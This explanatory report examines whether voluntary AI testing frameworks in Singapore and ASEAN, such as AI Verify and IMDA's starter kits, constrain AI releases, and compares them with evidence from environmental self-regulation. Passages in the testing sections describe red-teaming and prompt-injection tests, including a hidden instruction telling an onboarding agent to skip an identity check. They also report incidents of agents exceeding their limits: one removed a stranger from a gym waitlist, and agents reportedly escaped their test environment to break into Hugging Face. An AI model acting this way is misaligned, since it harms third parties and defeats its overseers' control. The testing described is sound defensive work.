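# Voluntary regional testing frameworks and whether they constrain the deployment of advanced AI

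## What these frameworks are and what would count as a constraint

A voluntary AI testing framework is a published method for checking an AI system, which companies can use or ignore without penalty. It usually contains tests, questions and a form for reporting the results. Governments in Southeast Asia have relied heavily on such frameworks. Singapore publishes a toolkit called AI Verify, and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) released a Guide on AI Governance and Ethics in February 2024. Trajano (2025), in *Charting ASEAN's Path to AI Governance*, attributes the preference for nonbinding documents partly to the wide gaps in technical capacity between ASEAN's members. A voluntary guide lets each government adapt the advice to its own circumstances. Trajano also argues that growing risks, such as faked videos during elections, now call for more binding rules.

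The companies that might use a framework are developers, which train AI models, and deployers, such as banks or hospitals, which put AI systems to use. A framework constrains a company if, without it, the company would have released something different, at a different time, or with different safeguards. The stakes are highest for advanced AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models and the products and agents that companies build on them.

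### Soft law and hard law

Soft law consists of written norms, such as guidelines, codes and declarations, that create no legal duty. Hard law is legally binding, and a breach can bring a penalty or an order. Shaffer and Pollack (2010), in *Hard Vs. Soft Law*, associate this distinction with legal positivists, who hold that a rule either binds or does not. They contrast this view with a rationalist one, in which hard and soft law have different attributes and states choose whichever suits the problem.

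Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, break the distinction into three scales. Obligation is how far a rule legally binds the parties. Precision is how unambiguously the rule states what they must or must not do. Delegation is how much authority third parties, such as courts or agencies, have to interpret the rule, apply it and settle disputes about it. Each scale can vary independently of the others. The 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere binds its parties and is quite precise, but it gives outside bodies almost no authority. Early European competition law was vague, but courts with strong powers turned it into a detailed body of rules.

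Abbott and colleagues place technical standards low on obligation, high on precision and low on delegation, and a detailed AI testing toolkit belongs in the same place. A list of principles such as fairness and transparency is lower still, because two firms can both profess fairness and do quite different things. (Their use of "soft" is broader than the everyday one: a binding treaty with vague terms also counts as soft on their scales.)

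Instruments can become stricter over time. The Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer was a binding treaty written in mostly general language. Two years later governments added precise duties in the Montreal Protocol, and afterwards a procedure for dealing with countries that did not comply. An AI testing toolkit would become stricter in a different order, because it is already precise. A legislature or regulator would first have to make the test compulsory, and someone other than the firm would then have to judge the result.

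Abbott and colleagues deliberately define legalization by the features of rules rather than their effects. If the definition included compliance, nobody could ask whether harder law produces more compliance. A firm may break a binding rule that no authority enforces, or closely follow a nonbinding standard because it expects everyone else to, as happens with many coordination standards. So a framework's legal status does not settle whether it constrains anyone.

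### What ASEAN and the European Union can each do

A regional body is an organisation through which neighbouring states act together, and states give these bodies very different powers. ASEAN has eleven members: Brunei, Cambodia, Indonesia, Laos, Malaysia, Myanmar, the Philippines, Singapore, Thailand, Timor-Leste and Vietnam. The *Charter of the Association of Southeast Asian Nations* (2007), which contains its founding rules, bases decisions on consultation and consensus and commits members not to interfere in one another's internal affairs. Members must pass any domestic legislation the Charter requires. Serious breaches of the Charter go to the ASEAN Summit, made up of the members' heads of state or government, so the offending government has a seat in the body that judges it. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes ASEAN's regional enforcement powers as limited.

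The European Union (EU) can pass binding laws. Under its treaty (European Union, 2012), a regulation is "binding in its entirety and directly applicable in all Member States", so a company in any member country must obey it even if the national parliament has not copied it into local law. The EU also produces soft law. *EU legal instruments*, an official summary on EUR-Lex, distinguishes regulations, directives and decisions, which are binding, from recommendations and opinions, which are not. But when a recommendation fails, the same institutions can replace it with a regulation. ASEAN has no parliament with legislative authority, as Trajano points out, and its secretariat has no comparable way to replace a failed recommendation with binding law.

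ASEAN governments can bind themselves by treaty. Modern Diplomacy's *From Soft Law to Hard Rules* cites the 2002 agreement on smoke haze as a precedent for a binding AI agreement, and says the current AI guides cannot override national law. On 14 November 2026, ministers from all eleven member countries signed the Digital Economy Framework Agreement in Manila. Ranosa-Joshi (2026), in *Asean's economic agenda gets big push as ministers seal concrete outcomes*, calls it ASEAN's first standalone, legally binding agreement on the digital economy. It covers AI, data flows, payments and cybersecurity, and is due to enter into force 180 days after signing. Cepeda (2026), in *ASEAN states sign Digital Economy Framework Agreement*, reports that members will implement it at different speeds.

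DEFA's weight for AI is hard to judge because a Taiwanese news report, 蕃新聞's *東協11國簽署數位經濟框架協定DEFA，條文尚未公布* (2026), found no published text or ratification procedure as of 15 November. Of the three scales, the agreement scores high on obligation and unknown on the other two. A binding clause that only required governments to "cooperate" on AI would not change a developer's release plans.

### Regions that build AI and regions that buy it

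Most of the firms at issue are outside Southeast Asia. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) counts notable models, which the research group Epoch AI selects by criteria such as technical advance and citations. In 2025 the United States produced 50, China 30 and South Korea 5, while Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom produced one each. The report's chart covers only selected places and includes no Southeast Asian country, although Singapore ranks in the top two countries for AI researchers per head. OpenAI released 19 of the models, Google 12, Alibaba 11 and Anthropic 7.

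A government with a developer on its territory can inspect the company's records, question its executives and, if the law allows, stop a model before anyone uses it. A government whose firms mainly buy AI has power mainly over deployers. It can attach conditions to a bank's licence or a public contract and restrict what companies sell in its market. These measures affect the developer only through lost sales. The developer may respond by improving the model everywhere, adding safeguards for that one market, or leaving it. Buyers do have some choice of supplier, since the best American model led its nearest Chinese rival by only 2.7% as of March 2026, according to Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026).

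How a developer releases a model also affects what a test can constrain. Stanford HAI found that 45 of 95 notable models in 2025 were released through internet access to a model on the developer's own servers, the most common route. The developer can alter or withdraw such a model after a bad test result. The second most common route was to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, for anyone to download without restriction. Once copies are in circulation, a test in Jakarta or Manila can influence only local deployers.

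Buyers also have less information when they test. Several of the most resource-intensive systems, including models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, come without details of their training code or the size of their training data. A hospital in Manila can check how a purchased model handles its patients' questions, but it can do little to check how the developer trained the model.

In a region that mostly buys AI, the most likely constraint is modest. A bank might postpone a chatbot or turn off one of its functions, while the underlying model stays on sale.

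### A ladder of effects

Claims that a framework "works" can refer to quite different events. In rough order of how much they cost the firm, these are:

1. A signature. The firm endorses the framework or joins the scheme.
2. A disclosure. The firm publishes a policy, a description of its system or a completed report form.
3. A test actually run. The firm applies the tests to the system it intends to release, and not to an older version or a demonstration.
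4. A fault fixed. The test reveals a problem, and the firm repairs it or adds a safeguard before release.
5. A release delayed or withheld. The firm gives up revenue, at least for a while, because of what the test revealed.

Only the fourth and fifth events change what reaches users, so only they can be constraints. The earlier events may lead to them. For instance, a published report gives customers and journalists something to check, and their reaction may push a firm to make a repair.

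Evidence is scarcer for effects that place a greater burden on firms. Governments and firms both like to announce signatures, but a firm that drops a product because of a poor test result has little reason to tell anyone. Public records therefore overstate the share of effects that are minor and can miss major ones.

### The comparison that shows a constraint

Even a withheld release does not by itself show that a framework constrained the firm, because the firm might have withheld it anyway. Suppose ten firms join a hypothetical scheme and eight of them fix a serious fault before launch. If seven of the eight would have found and fixed the fault through their own testing, the framework constrained one firm. Political scientists have raised the same doubt about treaties, since countries may comply with an agreement simply because it requires what they already planned to do.

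Nobody can observe what a firm would have done without the framework, so researchers need a comparison. The simplest is the same firm before and after it joined, but this is weak evidence in AI, where a new model, a public scandal or a demand from a large customer can change a firm's practice within the same few months. Comparing members with non-members introduces self-selection, because firms that already test carefully may be the ones that join.

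Better evidence comes from cases where something other than a firm's own attitude determined whether the framework covered it. Two similar countries might introduce the framework a year apart, or it might cover only companies above a certain size, so that researchers can compare firms just above and just below the threshold. Internal documents, such as minutes, would also be strong evidence about a single launch if they showed that managers had approved it, then reversed their decision after seeing the test result.

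The comparison can also reveal effects that don't show up in a simple record of conduct. Suppose competition is pushing every developer to shorten its safety testing, and one developer keeps its tests at full length because it promised to. Its conduct looks unchanged from year to year, but the promise has still constrained it, because it would otherwise have shortened the tests.

### The chain from joining to acting

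For a voluntary test to alter a risky release, four things have to happen in turn. The firm has to join. The test has to cover the relevant risk, since a test for biased lending decisions will not reveal that a model helps with computer break-ins. The test then has to detect the fault, and the firm has to act on the result. The chance of the whole sequence is a product:

chance of a changed release = P(join) × P(cover) × P(detect) × P(act)

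Each probability assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, so P(act), for example, is the chance that a firm acts once a test has shown it a fault. With purely illustrative figures:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06

Suppose that 40 out of 100 risky releases come from firms that have joined a framework. The test covers the relevant risk in 20 of those 40 and detects the fault in 12, and the firms change 6 of those 12 releases. Each step succeeds at least 40% of the time, but 94 of the 100 risky releases still go ahead unchanged. If the firms would have made 4 of the 6 changes anyway, the framework has constrained 2 releases in 100.

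The next table shows the effect of improving one link while the other three stay the same.

| Link and starting value | Changed releases per 100 if the link rises by 0.1 | Changed releases per 100 if the link rises to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Firm joins (0.4) | 7.5 | 15 |
| Test covers the risk (0.5) | 7.2 | 12 |
| Test detects the fault (0.6) | 7.0 | 10 |
| Firm acts (0.5) | 7.2 | 12 |

The weakest link gives the largest gain, here joining. The arithmetic is simple: any increase in one link gets multiplied by the other three, and their product is largest when the link left out is the smallest. A flawless detector, which is where much technical effort goes, would lift the total only from 6 to 10. (Equal percentage improvements are a different matter. Raising any one link by a fifth of its value gives 7.2.)

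A law could change two links at once by requiring every firm to run the test and to act on a bad result. If all of them obeyed, the figure would be 1 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 1 = 0.30, so 30 releases in 100 would be stopped, five times the voluntary figure. The other 70 would still go ahead, because requiring a test does not make it look for the right risk or find the fault.

In practice the links also affect one another. Firms that join only under compulsion may be less willing to act on what they learn. If universal membership cut P(act) from 0.5 to 0.3, the total would be 9 in 100 instead of the 15 in the table. A more demanding test may also drive volunteers away, because firms are free to leave a voluntary scheme. If raising coverage from 0.5 to 0.8 cut membership from 0.4 to 0.25, the total would stay at 6 in 100.

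## What the AI toolkits and guidelines ask a firm to do

Singapore's testing frameworks are detailed enough to follow step by step. Their publishers are the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), the government agency responsible for the digital sector, and its subsidiary, the AI Verify Foundation, which develops tests with companies. The oldest framework, AI Verify, is a general checklist with some testing software. Two newer guides, called Starter Kits, cover AI agents, which carry out tasks with little human supervision, and applications built on language models.

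### AI Verify

Singapore launched AI Verify in May 2022 for systems that classify or predict, such as a model that scores loan applicants. It covers 11 principles: transparency, explainability, reproducibility, safety, security, robustness, fairness, data governance, accountability, human oversight, and a final principle on inclusive growth and social and environmental well-being.

The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* breaks each principle down into outcomes, processes and evidence. Under transparency, for example, one outcome is that users know the system's purpose and limits. One process is to publish the system's accuracy and intended uses, and the published document is the evidence. The firm marks each process as done, not done or not applicable, and adds an explanation.

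The software tests only three of the principles: fairness, explainability and robustness. AI Verify Foundation's *How it works* explains that the firm loads a saved copy of its model and a set of test data. The software runs the data through the model and examines the outputs, not the model's inner workings. A fairness test compares results between groups of people. An explainability test estimates which inputs influenced a prediction most, and a robustness test alters the inputs slightly to see whether the prediction changes. The rest of the assessment is 11 checklists with 85 criteria in total, so it depends largely on the firm's description of its own procedures.

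At the end, the firm generates a report, which it can show to customers, use internally or do nothing with. The AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Sample Report* (2023), on a fictional company's credit-risk model, is 71 pages long.

AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Primer* (2023) states that the toolkit does not define ethical standards, "i.e. no pass or fail". Suppose a bank's model approves 60% of applicants from one group and 45% from another. The software can calculate the gap of 15 percentage points, but the bank decides whether that gap is acceptable. When Singapore's ministry for digital development (MDDI) announced the toolkit in *Singapore launches world's first AI testing framework and toolkit to promote transparency*, it described AI Verify as a way to validate a developer's own claims and said it did not guarantee that a tested system would be safe or free from bias.

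The 2023 toolkit could not test generative AI, which produces text or images. In 2025 AI Verify Foundation announced an expanded checklist that covers it. A checklist of procedures still shows little about what a chatbot will tell a customer, so IMDA wrote the first Starter Kit to address this.

### A bank chatbot, from risk list to report

IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* is a set of voluntary guidelines for applications built on large language models (LLMs), the models that power chatbots. IMDA published it in January 2026, after more than 60 companies gave feedback in a public consultation. The guidelines apply mainly just before launch, when the firm has already built the application and its safeguards. IMDA divides the work into three steps: identify the risks, test for them and assess the results.

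A bank might introduce a chatbot to answer customers' questions about loans and cards, paying for access to a developer's language model. When a customer asks a question, the chatbot would look up relevant passages in the bank's product documents, and the model would write an answer from them.

**Step 1: risks and thresholds.** The bank begins by listing how customers will use the chatbot. It then goes through five risks that IMDA considers the most common:

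- The chatbot invents or misstates facts, such as an interest rate.
- It makes recommendations that are systematically unfair to some group.
- It produces harmful or illegal content, or content that violates the bank's policies.
- It leaks sensitive information, such as another customer's records.
- It gives in to adversarial prompts, which are messages written to override its safeguards.

The bank decides which of these risks matter, mainly by asking whether a bad answer could cause legal trouble or damage its reputation. It might consider unfair recommendations a minor risk if the chatbot only explains fees, but a serious one if it suggests loans. IMDA advises running a few simple tests even for minor risks.

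The bank also sets its own passing mark, because IMDA holds that no single baseline can suit both a medical tool and a general enquiry service. IMDA does recommend that the chatbot have no failures on test prompts about illegal content and topics such as self-harm, and if a regulation specifies a figure, the bank must meet it. Otherwise the bank can compare the chatbot with its human staff, an earlier version, a competitor's product or the underlying model.

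Litmus, a testing service for Singapore's government agencies, has 1,600 prompts and a default threshold of 95% safe responses, which agencies can adjust. If an agency ran every prompt once, a chatbot could give 80 unsafe answers and still meet the default. A single failure on a high-stakes topic would call for investigation whatever the overall score.

**Step 2: testing.** The bank first tests the whole application from the outside. Testers check the chatbot's factual accuracy by asking it questions with known answers. They also ask about unrelated subjects, which the chatbot should decline to discuss. To check for bias, they can change one detail about an imaginary customer, such as gender, and see whether the recommendation changes.

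Fixed sets of questions work best for problems that the bank can foresee. For other problems, IMDA recommends red teaming, which usually means testing a system by attacking it as an adversary would. For example, a tester might pose as a bank employee or spread a forbidden request over several messages. IMDA also counts testing with harmless but confusing conversations as red teaming.

The bank can then test the parts separately, including the filters on incoming and outgoing messages, the standing instructions to the model and the document search. This can uncover faults even when the chatbot's answers are correct. For example, a chatbot might quote the right loan rate even though its search found the wrong document, and then get the next customer's rate wrong.

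The number of prompts matters a great deal. IMDA suggests at least 30 to 50 for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one. If the chatbot fails on a fraction *f* of prompts, and the *n* test prompts are a random sample of what users will ask, then:

chance of seeing at least one failure = 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ

With 200 prompts, the bank has an 87% chance of catching a fault that occurs once in 100 prompts, but only an 18% chance of catching one that occurs once in 1,000. IMDA acknowledges that rare faults require far more prompts. It estimates that detecting a failure rate of 0.01% (about 100 bad answers in a million) with 99.99% confidence takes roughly 10,000 prompts. The formula gives about 92,000, and 10,000 prompts would provide only 63% confidence.

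Firms often use another language model to grade the replies because paying people to read thousands of them is expensive. IMDA warns that such a grader can be inconsistent or share the weaknesses it is supposed to find, and recommends that human experts check a sample.

In step 3, the bank compares the scores with its thresholds and examines the failures. A chatbot that is 99% accurate may pass even though the other 1% of its answers are dangerous, in which case IMDA advises tightening the threshold. The bank may also relax a threshold after seeing the results if it has evidence and documents the change. IMDA warns against quietly relaxing a threshold just to pass, but the guidelines don't assign anyone outside the bank to check.

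Project Moonshot, the free software that accompanies the kit, grades results from A to E, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Run Starter Kit for LLM-based App Testing*. The grades have no legal effect, though they make the outcome look more official. The bank can launch a chatbot that got an E and keep the result to itself, or it can fix the fault, run the tests again and publish everything. IMDA recommends repeating the tests after any significant change, including a change of model.

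### When the chatbot can act

On 14 October 2026, IMDA announced the Starter Kit for Testing Agentic Systems for Safety and Reliability. *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents for safety* (Chee, 2026) reports that IMDA consulted government agencies and more than 20 deployers and testers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Singtel. The announcement followed months of reports about agents acting in unintended ways.

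One of these incidents shows why an agent needs a different test. A user in Australia told an agent to book a gym class, and the agent found a weakness in the booking system and removed another person from the waitlist. A tester who checked only whether the user got a place could have recorded a success. The October kit therefore covers every step the agent takes to reach a result: which tools it used, what information it read, what it decided, whether it stayed within its permissions and whether the safeguards worked.

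AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) lists four steps: identify the risks, design tests, analyse the results and activity logs, and keep monitoring and retesting. Suppose the bank now wants an agent to open accounts for new customers. Singapore's OCBC already has an agent for client onboarding, which it presented at an industry meeting described in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing agentic AI systems in the real world*.

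For the first step, the bank can draw on Singapore's separate governance framework for agents. Inside Privacy's *Singapore issues governance and security guidance for agentic AI* lists the framework's main factors, including access to sensitive data, the agent's autonomy and whether its actions are reversible. Approving an account for a criminal is a larger risk than reading an application form, because the money may be gone before anyone notices.

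The bank could then design a test in which an applicant's document contains a hidden instruction to skip the identity check. Rejecting the applicant would be the right result, but the logs might show that the agent followed the hidden instruction and rejected the applicant for an unrelated reason, such as a missing postcode. The bank would then have a fault to fix. After launch, the bank would keep checking the logs, since customers will send documents that no tester thought of.

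Here too, the bank decides which agent to test and whether to launch it. The October kit is guidance, though CNA's *Singapore government running trials to understand how to implement AI agents responsibly* (2026) reports that the government is reviewing and strengthening its frameworks for such agents.

### The ASEAN guides and the AI Safety Network

The ASEAN Guide on AI Governance and Ethics is much less technical. It contains seven principles, close to those in AI Verify, and advice on four areas of management: responsibilities inside the firm, the degree of human involvement in decisions, the running of AI systems, and communication with the people those systems affect. Singapore's 2020 model framework covers the same four areas. A firm can use the guide's risk assessment template to answer questions about its system and describe its safeguards, but it need not send the answers to anyone.

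Governments also receive recommendations, such as training workers and investing in research. A member state that ignores them breaks no obligation.

ASEAN added a supplement on generative AI in 2025. It is mostly advice to policymakers and covers risks such as false but convincing answers, deepfakes, leaks of confidential data and copyright infringement. In its section on testing and assurance, ASEAN recommends developing benchmarks and tools that suit the region. A benchmark is a standard set of test questions with a method for scoring the answers. IMDA has taken up part of this work. In its January kit, it listed two ASEAN benchmarks as under development, one on general facts about the region and one on content that is harmful or illegal there, with release to begin in 2026. These could matter to a bank in Jakarta, because a model that passes an American test for hateful language may still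 fail to recognize insults used in Indonesia.

In October 2025 ASEAN's leaders declared the creation of an ASEAN AI Safety Network, with a secretariat in Kuala Lumpur. Governments can use the Network to share research, expertise and testing methods. The declaration is soft law and gives the secretariat no authority to inspect a developer or stop a release. Setting up the Network comes before even the first event on the ladder of effects, a firm's signature. The Network could affect releases indirectly if it gave national regulators tests they could not afford to develop alone.

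The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has a method called HUDERIA for assessing the effects of AI on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Its committee on AI adopted the method in 2024. An organisation first examines the setting in which it would use an AI system, then consults the people the system may affect. Next, it assesses how severe each harm would be, how many people it would reach, whether it would be reversible and how likely it is. Finally, it plans how to reduce the harms.

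A bank that used HUDERIA on its loan model would have to think about rejected applicants, who never see the software. It might decide not to automate the decision at all, an option it would be less likely to consider when following a guide for testing a finished application. But HUDERIA has no test prompts or scores, so two assessors could more easily reach different conclusions about the same system. It is also nonbinding, though it accompanies a binding treaty, the Council of Europe's 2024 convention on AI. The treaty requires the countries that join to adopt measures for assessing and reducing risks, but they can choose a different method.

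### Members, tests and changed releases

The AI Verify Foundation had more than 200 members by January 2026, including Google, IBM and Microsoft. Membership is a poor measure of how much testing companies do, since a company can join without testing any product. A company can also use the free toolkits without joining, and nobody counts how often that happens.

The best public evidence of tests comes from two programmes that pair deployers with specialist testing firms. The first, the Global AI Assurance Pilot, ran from February to May 2025, and in it 16 testers examined applications from 17 deployers. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025) places the participants in Singapore and eight other jurisdictions. In July 2025 the pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange ISE and ATxSummit 2026*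 (2026) counts 30 applications from 14 sectors by May 2026. That total equals the pilot's 17 plus the 13 newer cases presented that month, so the Sandbox probably added only about 13 in its first ten months.

The tests covered real products. The technology arm of Thailand's Kasikornbank had an internal chatbot tested in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai written in Roman letters. A Singapore hospital tested a chatbot that gives junior doctors guidance on diagnosis and drug doses. During the pilot, the British firm Advai used adversarial prompts to test CheckMate, a volunteer WhatsApp service that helps people identify scams. Advai began with prompts from public collections, including 300 from one set and 100 from another, and then had people write 386 more that resembled the service's actual traffic. IMDA concluded in its account of the case that the custom prompts were essential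 for finding weaknesses particular to CheckMate.

Across the whole pilot, the organisers similarly found that risks often depended on the industry, language and culture in which a firm used its application, according to the announcement on PR Newswire. EDB's *Initiative by IMDA, AI Verify Foundation tests AI accuracy, trustworthiness* reports that human experts were also necessary at every stage, from choosing the tests to interpreting the results. Both findings make testing more expensive, because a firm cannot rely on a standard, automated test alone.

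It is much harder to tell whether any of this changed a release. The rules in AI Verify Foundation and IMDA's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) keep the results confidential between the deployer and the tester. Participants publish a case study with their methods, thresholds and difficulties, but need not publish the scores. So the public can learn how a tester examined Kasikornbank's chatbot without learning how many answers failed or whether the bank changed anything. Regulators may observe unless a participant refuses.

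The organisers set these rules to reduce obstacles to adopting AI, gather material for future standards and help a market for testing grow. A firm that feared publicity or punishment might never have let an outsider examine its system. But the same confidentiality prevents researchers from counting repairs or delayed launches.

One of IMDA's published cases comes closer to showing an effect. CREX, a start-up whose software estimates hotels' carbon emissions, did not know where to begin with AI risks. With help from IMDA and the consulting firm Deloitte, it identified wrong emissions figures as its main concern and based its tests and safeguards on that analysis. IMDA reports that systematic testing is now part of CREX's development process. This is good evidence that guidance can change how a small firm works, although IMDA does not identify a fault that CREX would otherwise have released.

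The firm keeps most of the important decisions under all of these arrangements:

| Decision | AI Verify | Starter Kits | Assurance Sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which system to test | Firm | Firm | Firm applies, organisers select |
| Which risks to test for | Firm | Firm | Firm and outside tester |
| Who runs the tests | Firm, or an auditor it hires | Firm, or a tester it hires | Outside tester |
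| What result is good enough | Firm | Firm, unless a law sets a figure | Firm, with the tester |
| Who sees the results | Anyone the firm chooses | Anyone the firm chooses | Firm and tester, unless they agree to share |
| Whether to release | Firm | Firm | Firm |

### Accrediting testers and standardising tests

In May 2026 the Foundation announced the AI Tester Accreditation Programme, which officially recognises firms as competent to test AI. Accreditation is not a judgement on any product. In October the Foundation named the first five accredited firms: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan.

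Testers applying for accreditation must demonstrate their testing methods, for instance against the January Starter Kit, and show that they are financially sound and able to deliver. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* says accreditation is free, lasts 12 months and applies to specific kinds of testing. A firm accredited to test chatbots might therefore not be accredited to test agents. The Foundation also cautions that a tester's assessment does not cover later changes to a system, newly emerging risks or problems that arise when it connects to other companies' software.

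Accreditation should help a bank avoid an incompetent tester, but the bank still chooses the tester, usually pays for the work and sets its scope. Testers can also have close ties to the Foundation. Resaro, for example, is one of its leading corporate members. Such ties are a reason for the Foundation to publish how it judges applicants, though they are not evidence of lax assessment.

Singapore is also trying to turn its methods into an international standard. *Singapore champions new global AI testing standardisation efforts*, from EnterpriseSG, the government agency in charge of standards, describes ISO/IEC 42119-8, which Singapore proposed in April 2026 to cover benchmarks and red teaming for generative AI. The proposal builds on AI Verify and the January Starter Kit. It is meant to make results reproducible and comparable. At present, a 95% score from one tester may reflect easier prompts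 or a more lenient grader than a 90% score from another. A standard could set the procedure and still leave the passing mark to each firm. Like other ISO standards, it would be voluntary unless a law or contract required it.

### What an application test cannot show about the model

Singapore has good reason to emphasise applications. The same model can be harmless in a poetry app and dangerous in a clinic, and connecting it to a firm's data and software creates new ways to fail. The pilot's organisers noted that testers mostly concentrated on models and neglected finished products, so the Sandbox excludes tests of the underlying model.

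A safe application does not show that the model it uses is safe. Suppose the bank's chatbot refuses to write a fraudulent letter. The model may have refused, or a filter may have blocked the request before it reached the model. If it was the filter, another company could use the same model without it and get the letter. The bank can repeat the test with the filter off, as IMDA suggests, to see how the model itself responds, but this only covers the prompts the bank tries.

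A bank also has little reason to test most of an advanced model's abilities, such as breaking into computer networks. The most serious incidents that Chee describes took place under the developers' own control. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped their testing environment and broken into Hugging Face, a large repository of AI software, to complete a task. No test of a Singapore bank's chatbot would have revealed that risk.

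AI Verify's technical tests also require a saved copy of the model, which a customer who uses a model over the internet does not have. IMDA suggests that firms consider the tests that major developers run on their own models when judging how likely a problem is. The bank then relies partly on what the developer reports, and its conclusions may no longer hold if the developer replaces the model after the bank has finished testing.

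Singapore has one document about testing the models themselves. The Catalogue of LLM Evaluations, which the AI Verify Foundation published in 2023, recommends a minimum set of safety tests for developers to run before they release a model, and its categories include extreme risks. The Foundation's *Resource Library* lists it as a draft, and developers can choose whether to run the tests.

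## Who joins voluntary schemes and whether joining changes conduct

Voluntary schemes to reduce pollution are easier to study than AI testing frameworks. Since 1987, American factories above a certain size have had to report their emissions of more than 200 toxic chemicals to the Toxics Release Inventory, a public database run by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The requirement applies whether or not a factory's owner belongs to a voluntary environmental scheme, so researchers can compare members with non-members.

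Most of the studies below therefore concern national programmes in the United States rather than regional schemes like ASEAN's. They are still relevant because firms in both settings must decide whether to join a scheme that has little power to punish them, and how much work to do once they have joined. But American factories also faced binding pollution laws, government inspections and compulsory reporting, and ASEAN has no equivalent for AI. If a voluntary scheme failed even with that support, a similar one in Southeast Asia will probably struggle too. A success in the United States is weaker evidence that a similar scheme would work there, because it may have depended on the inspections.

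### Self-selection and free riding

Self-selection does not only bring in careful firms. A heavy polluter may join a scheme because it needs advice or a better reputation.

Heavy polluters often join voluntary environmental schemes. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the American chemical industry's own programme, were more likely to be large, to have well-known names, and to pollute more than other firms of their size and type. *Green Clubs and Voluntary Governance* (Potoski and Prakash, 2005) found a different pattern for ISO 14001, an international standard for environmental management. Factories that sometimes broke clean air rules were more likely to join than those that always or never did. *Do voluntary environmental programs reduce emissions?* (Kube, von Graevenitz and colleagues) found that the EU's scheme mainly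 attracted large, energy-intensive manufacturers in Germany.

Free riding means benefiting from other people's effort without contributing. Chemical companies share a reputation, and industry polls showed that most of the public did not distinguish one from another. In 1984, a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the reputation of the whole industry. If half the companies clean up, the rest benefit too, even if they never join a voluntary scheme.

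Members can also free-ride by joining and doing very little. King and Lenox compare membership to insurance, because after an accident a member can cite the scheme as evidence that it took care. This works as long as outsiders can't tell which members have done the work. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox 2004) discusses the related problems of adverse selection, where poor performers may join to hide among better ones, and moral hazard, where members may slacken once they have joined.

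### How researchers correct for self-selection

Suppose the firms about to join a scheme are already cutting emissions by 6% a year, while other firms are cutting theirs by 2%. After the scheme starts, the rates rise to 7% and 3%.

| | Yearly cut before | Yearly cut after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Members | 6% | 7% | +1 point |
| Non-members | 2% | 3% | +1 point |
| Gap | 4 points | 4 points | 0 |

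The scheme's organisers could truthfully announce that members cut emissions more than twice as fast as everyone else. If both groups started with 100 tonnes a year, then after five years at the new rates the members would emit about 70 tonnes and the others about 86. But the gap of 4 points existed before anyone joined. The members did speed up by 1 point, and so did the firms that stayed out, perhaps because cleaner equipment became cheaper. Researchers subtract one change from the other:

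effect of joining = (7 − 6) − (3 − 2) = 0

This method is called difference-in-differences. It can also reveal a benefit that the raw figures don't show. If slow improvers joined and went from cutting 1% a year to 3%, while other firms stayed at 4%, the members would still look worse, but joining would have added 2 percentage points to their annual cuts. The method assumes that members and non-members would have changed by the same amount without the scheme. That assumption fails if, for example, the members had already made all the cheap reductions.

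Researchers can make the assumption more plausible by matching, which means comparing each member only with non-members of similar size, industry and energy use. But they can match firms only on what they can measure, and a firm's records rarely show how much its managers care about pollution.

Researchers can deal with hidden differences between firms that join and firms that don't by using an instrument, which is something that makes a firm more likely to join but doesn't affect its pollution in any other way. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, give the example of Dow Chemical. Political pressure over a Dow plant in New Jersey might persuade the company to join a scheme that also covers its plant in Louisiana. The pressure in New Jersey gives Dow no direct reason to clean up in Louisiana, so if the Louisiana plant improves, the scheme is the likely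 cause. The instrument would be misleading if Dow developed cleaner equipment for New Jersey and installed it in Louisiana too.

### Responsible Care

The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main trade association of the American chemical industry, created the Responsible Care programme in 1989, when the industry was very unpopular. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% to 14% between 1980 and 1990. The association required all members to adopt the programme's ten principles and six codes, which contained more than 100 management practices.

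The codes required firms to have certain procedures, but set no targets for cutting pollution. King and Lenox point out that a firm could meet the requirement for "ongoing reduction of wastes" by using less paper in its offices. Each firm assessed its own progress every year, and its chief executive signed the assessment. The association could expel members that persistently ignored the codes, but had never done so by the time of the study.

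King and Lenox followed 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, so that a pound of arsenic counted as much as 5,000 pounds of isopropyl alcohol. They compared each facility's emissions with what they would expect for its size and line of business.

Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the whole industry, but members improved no faster than non-members, and in some of the calculations they improved more slowly. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. They are therefore cautious about the evidence that the programme did harm, and more confident that it did not help. Lenox told The Duke Chronicle (*Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002) that the industry's progress came mainly from public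 pressure and more efficient production.

Comparing each firm with itself over time relied on the few firms that joined or left during the study. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to solve this problem with instrumental variables, including the characteristics of a firm's other plants. Their data covered 3,278 plants and 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% compared with similar plants outside the programme. Pollution across all the plants was falling by about 4% a year, so the increase would offset between three and four years of that decline.

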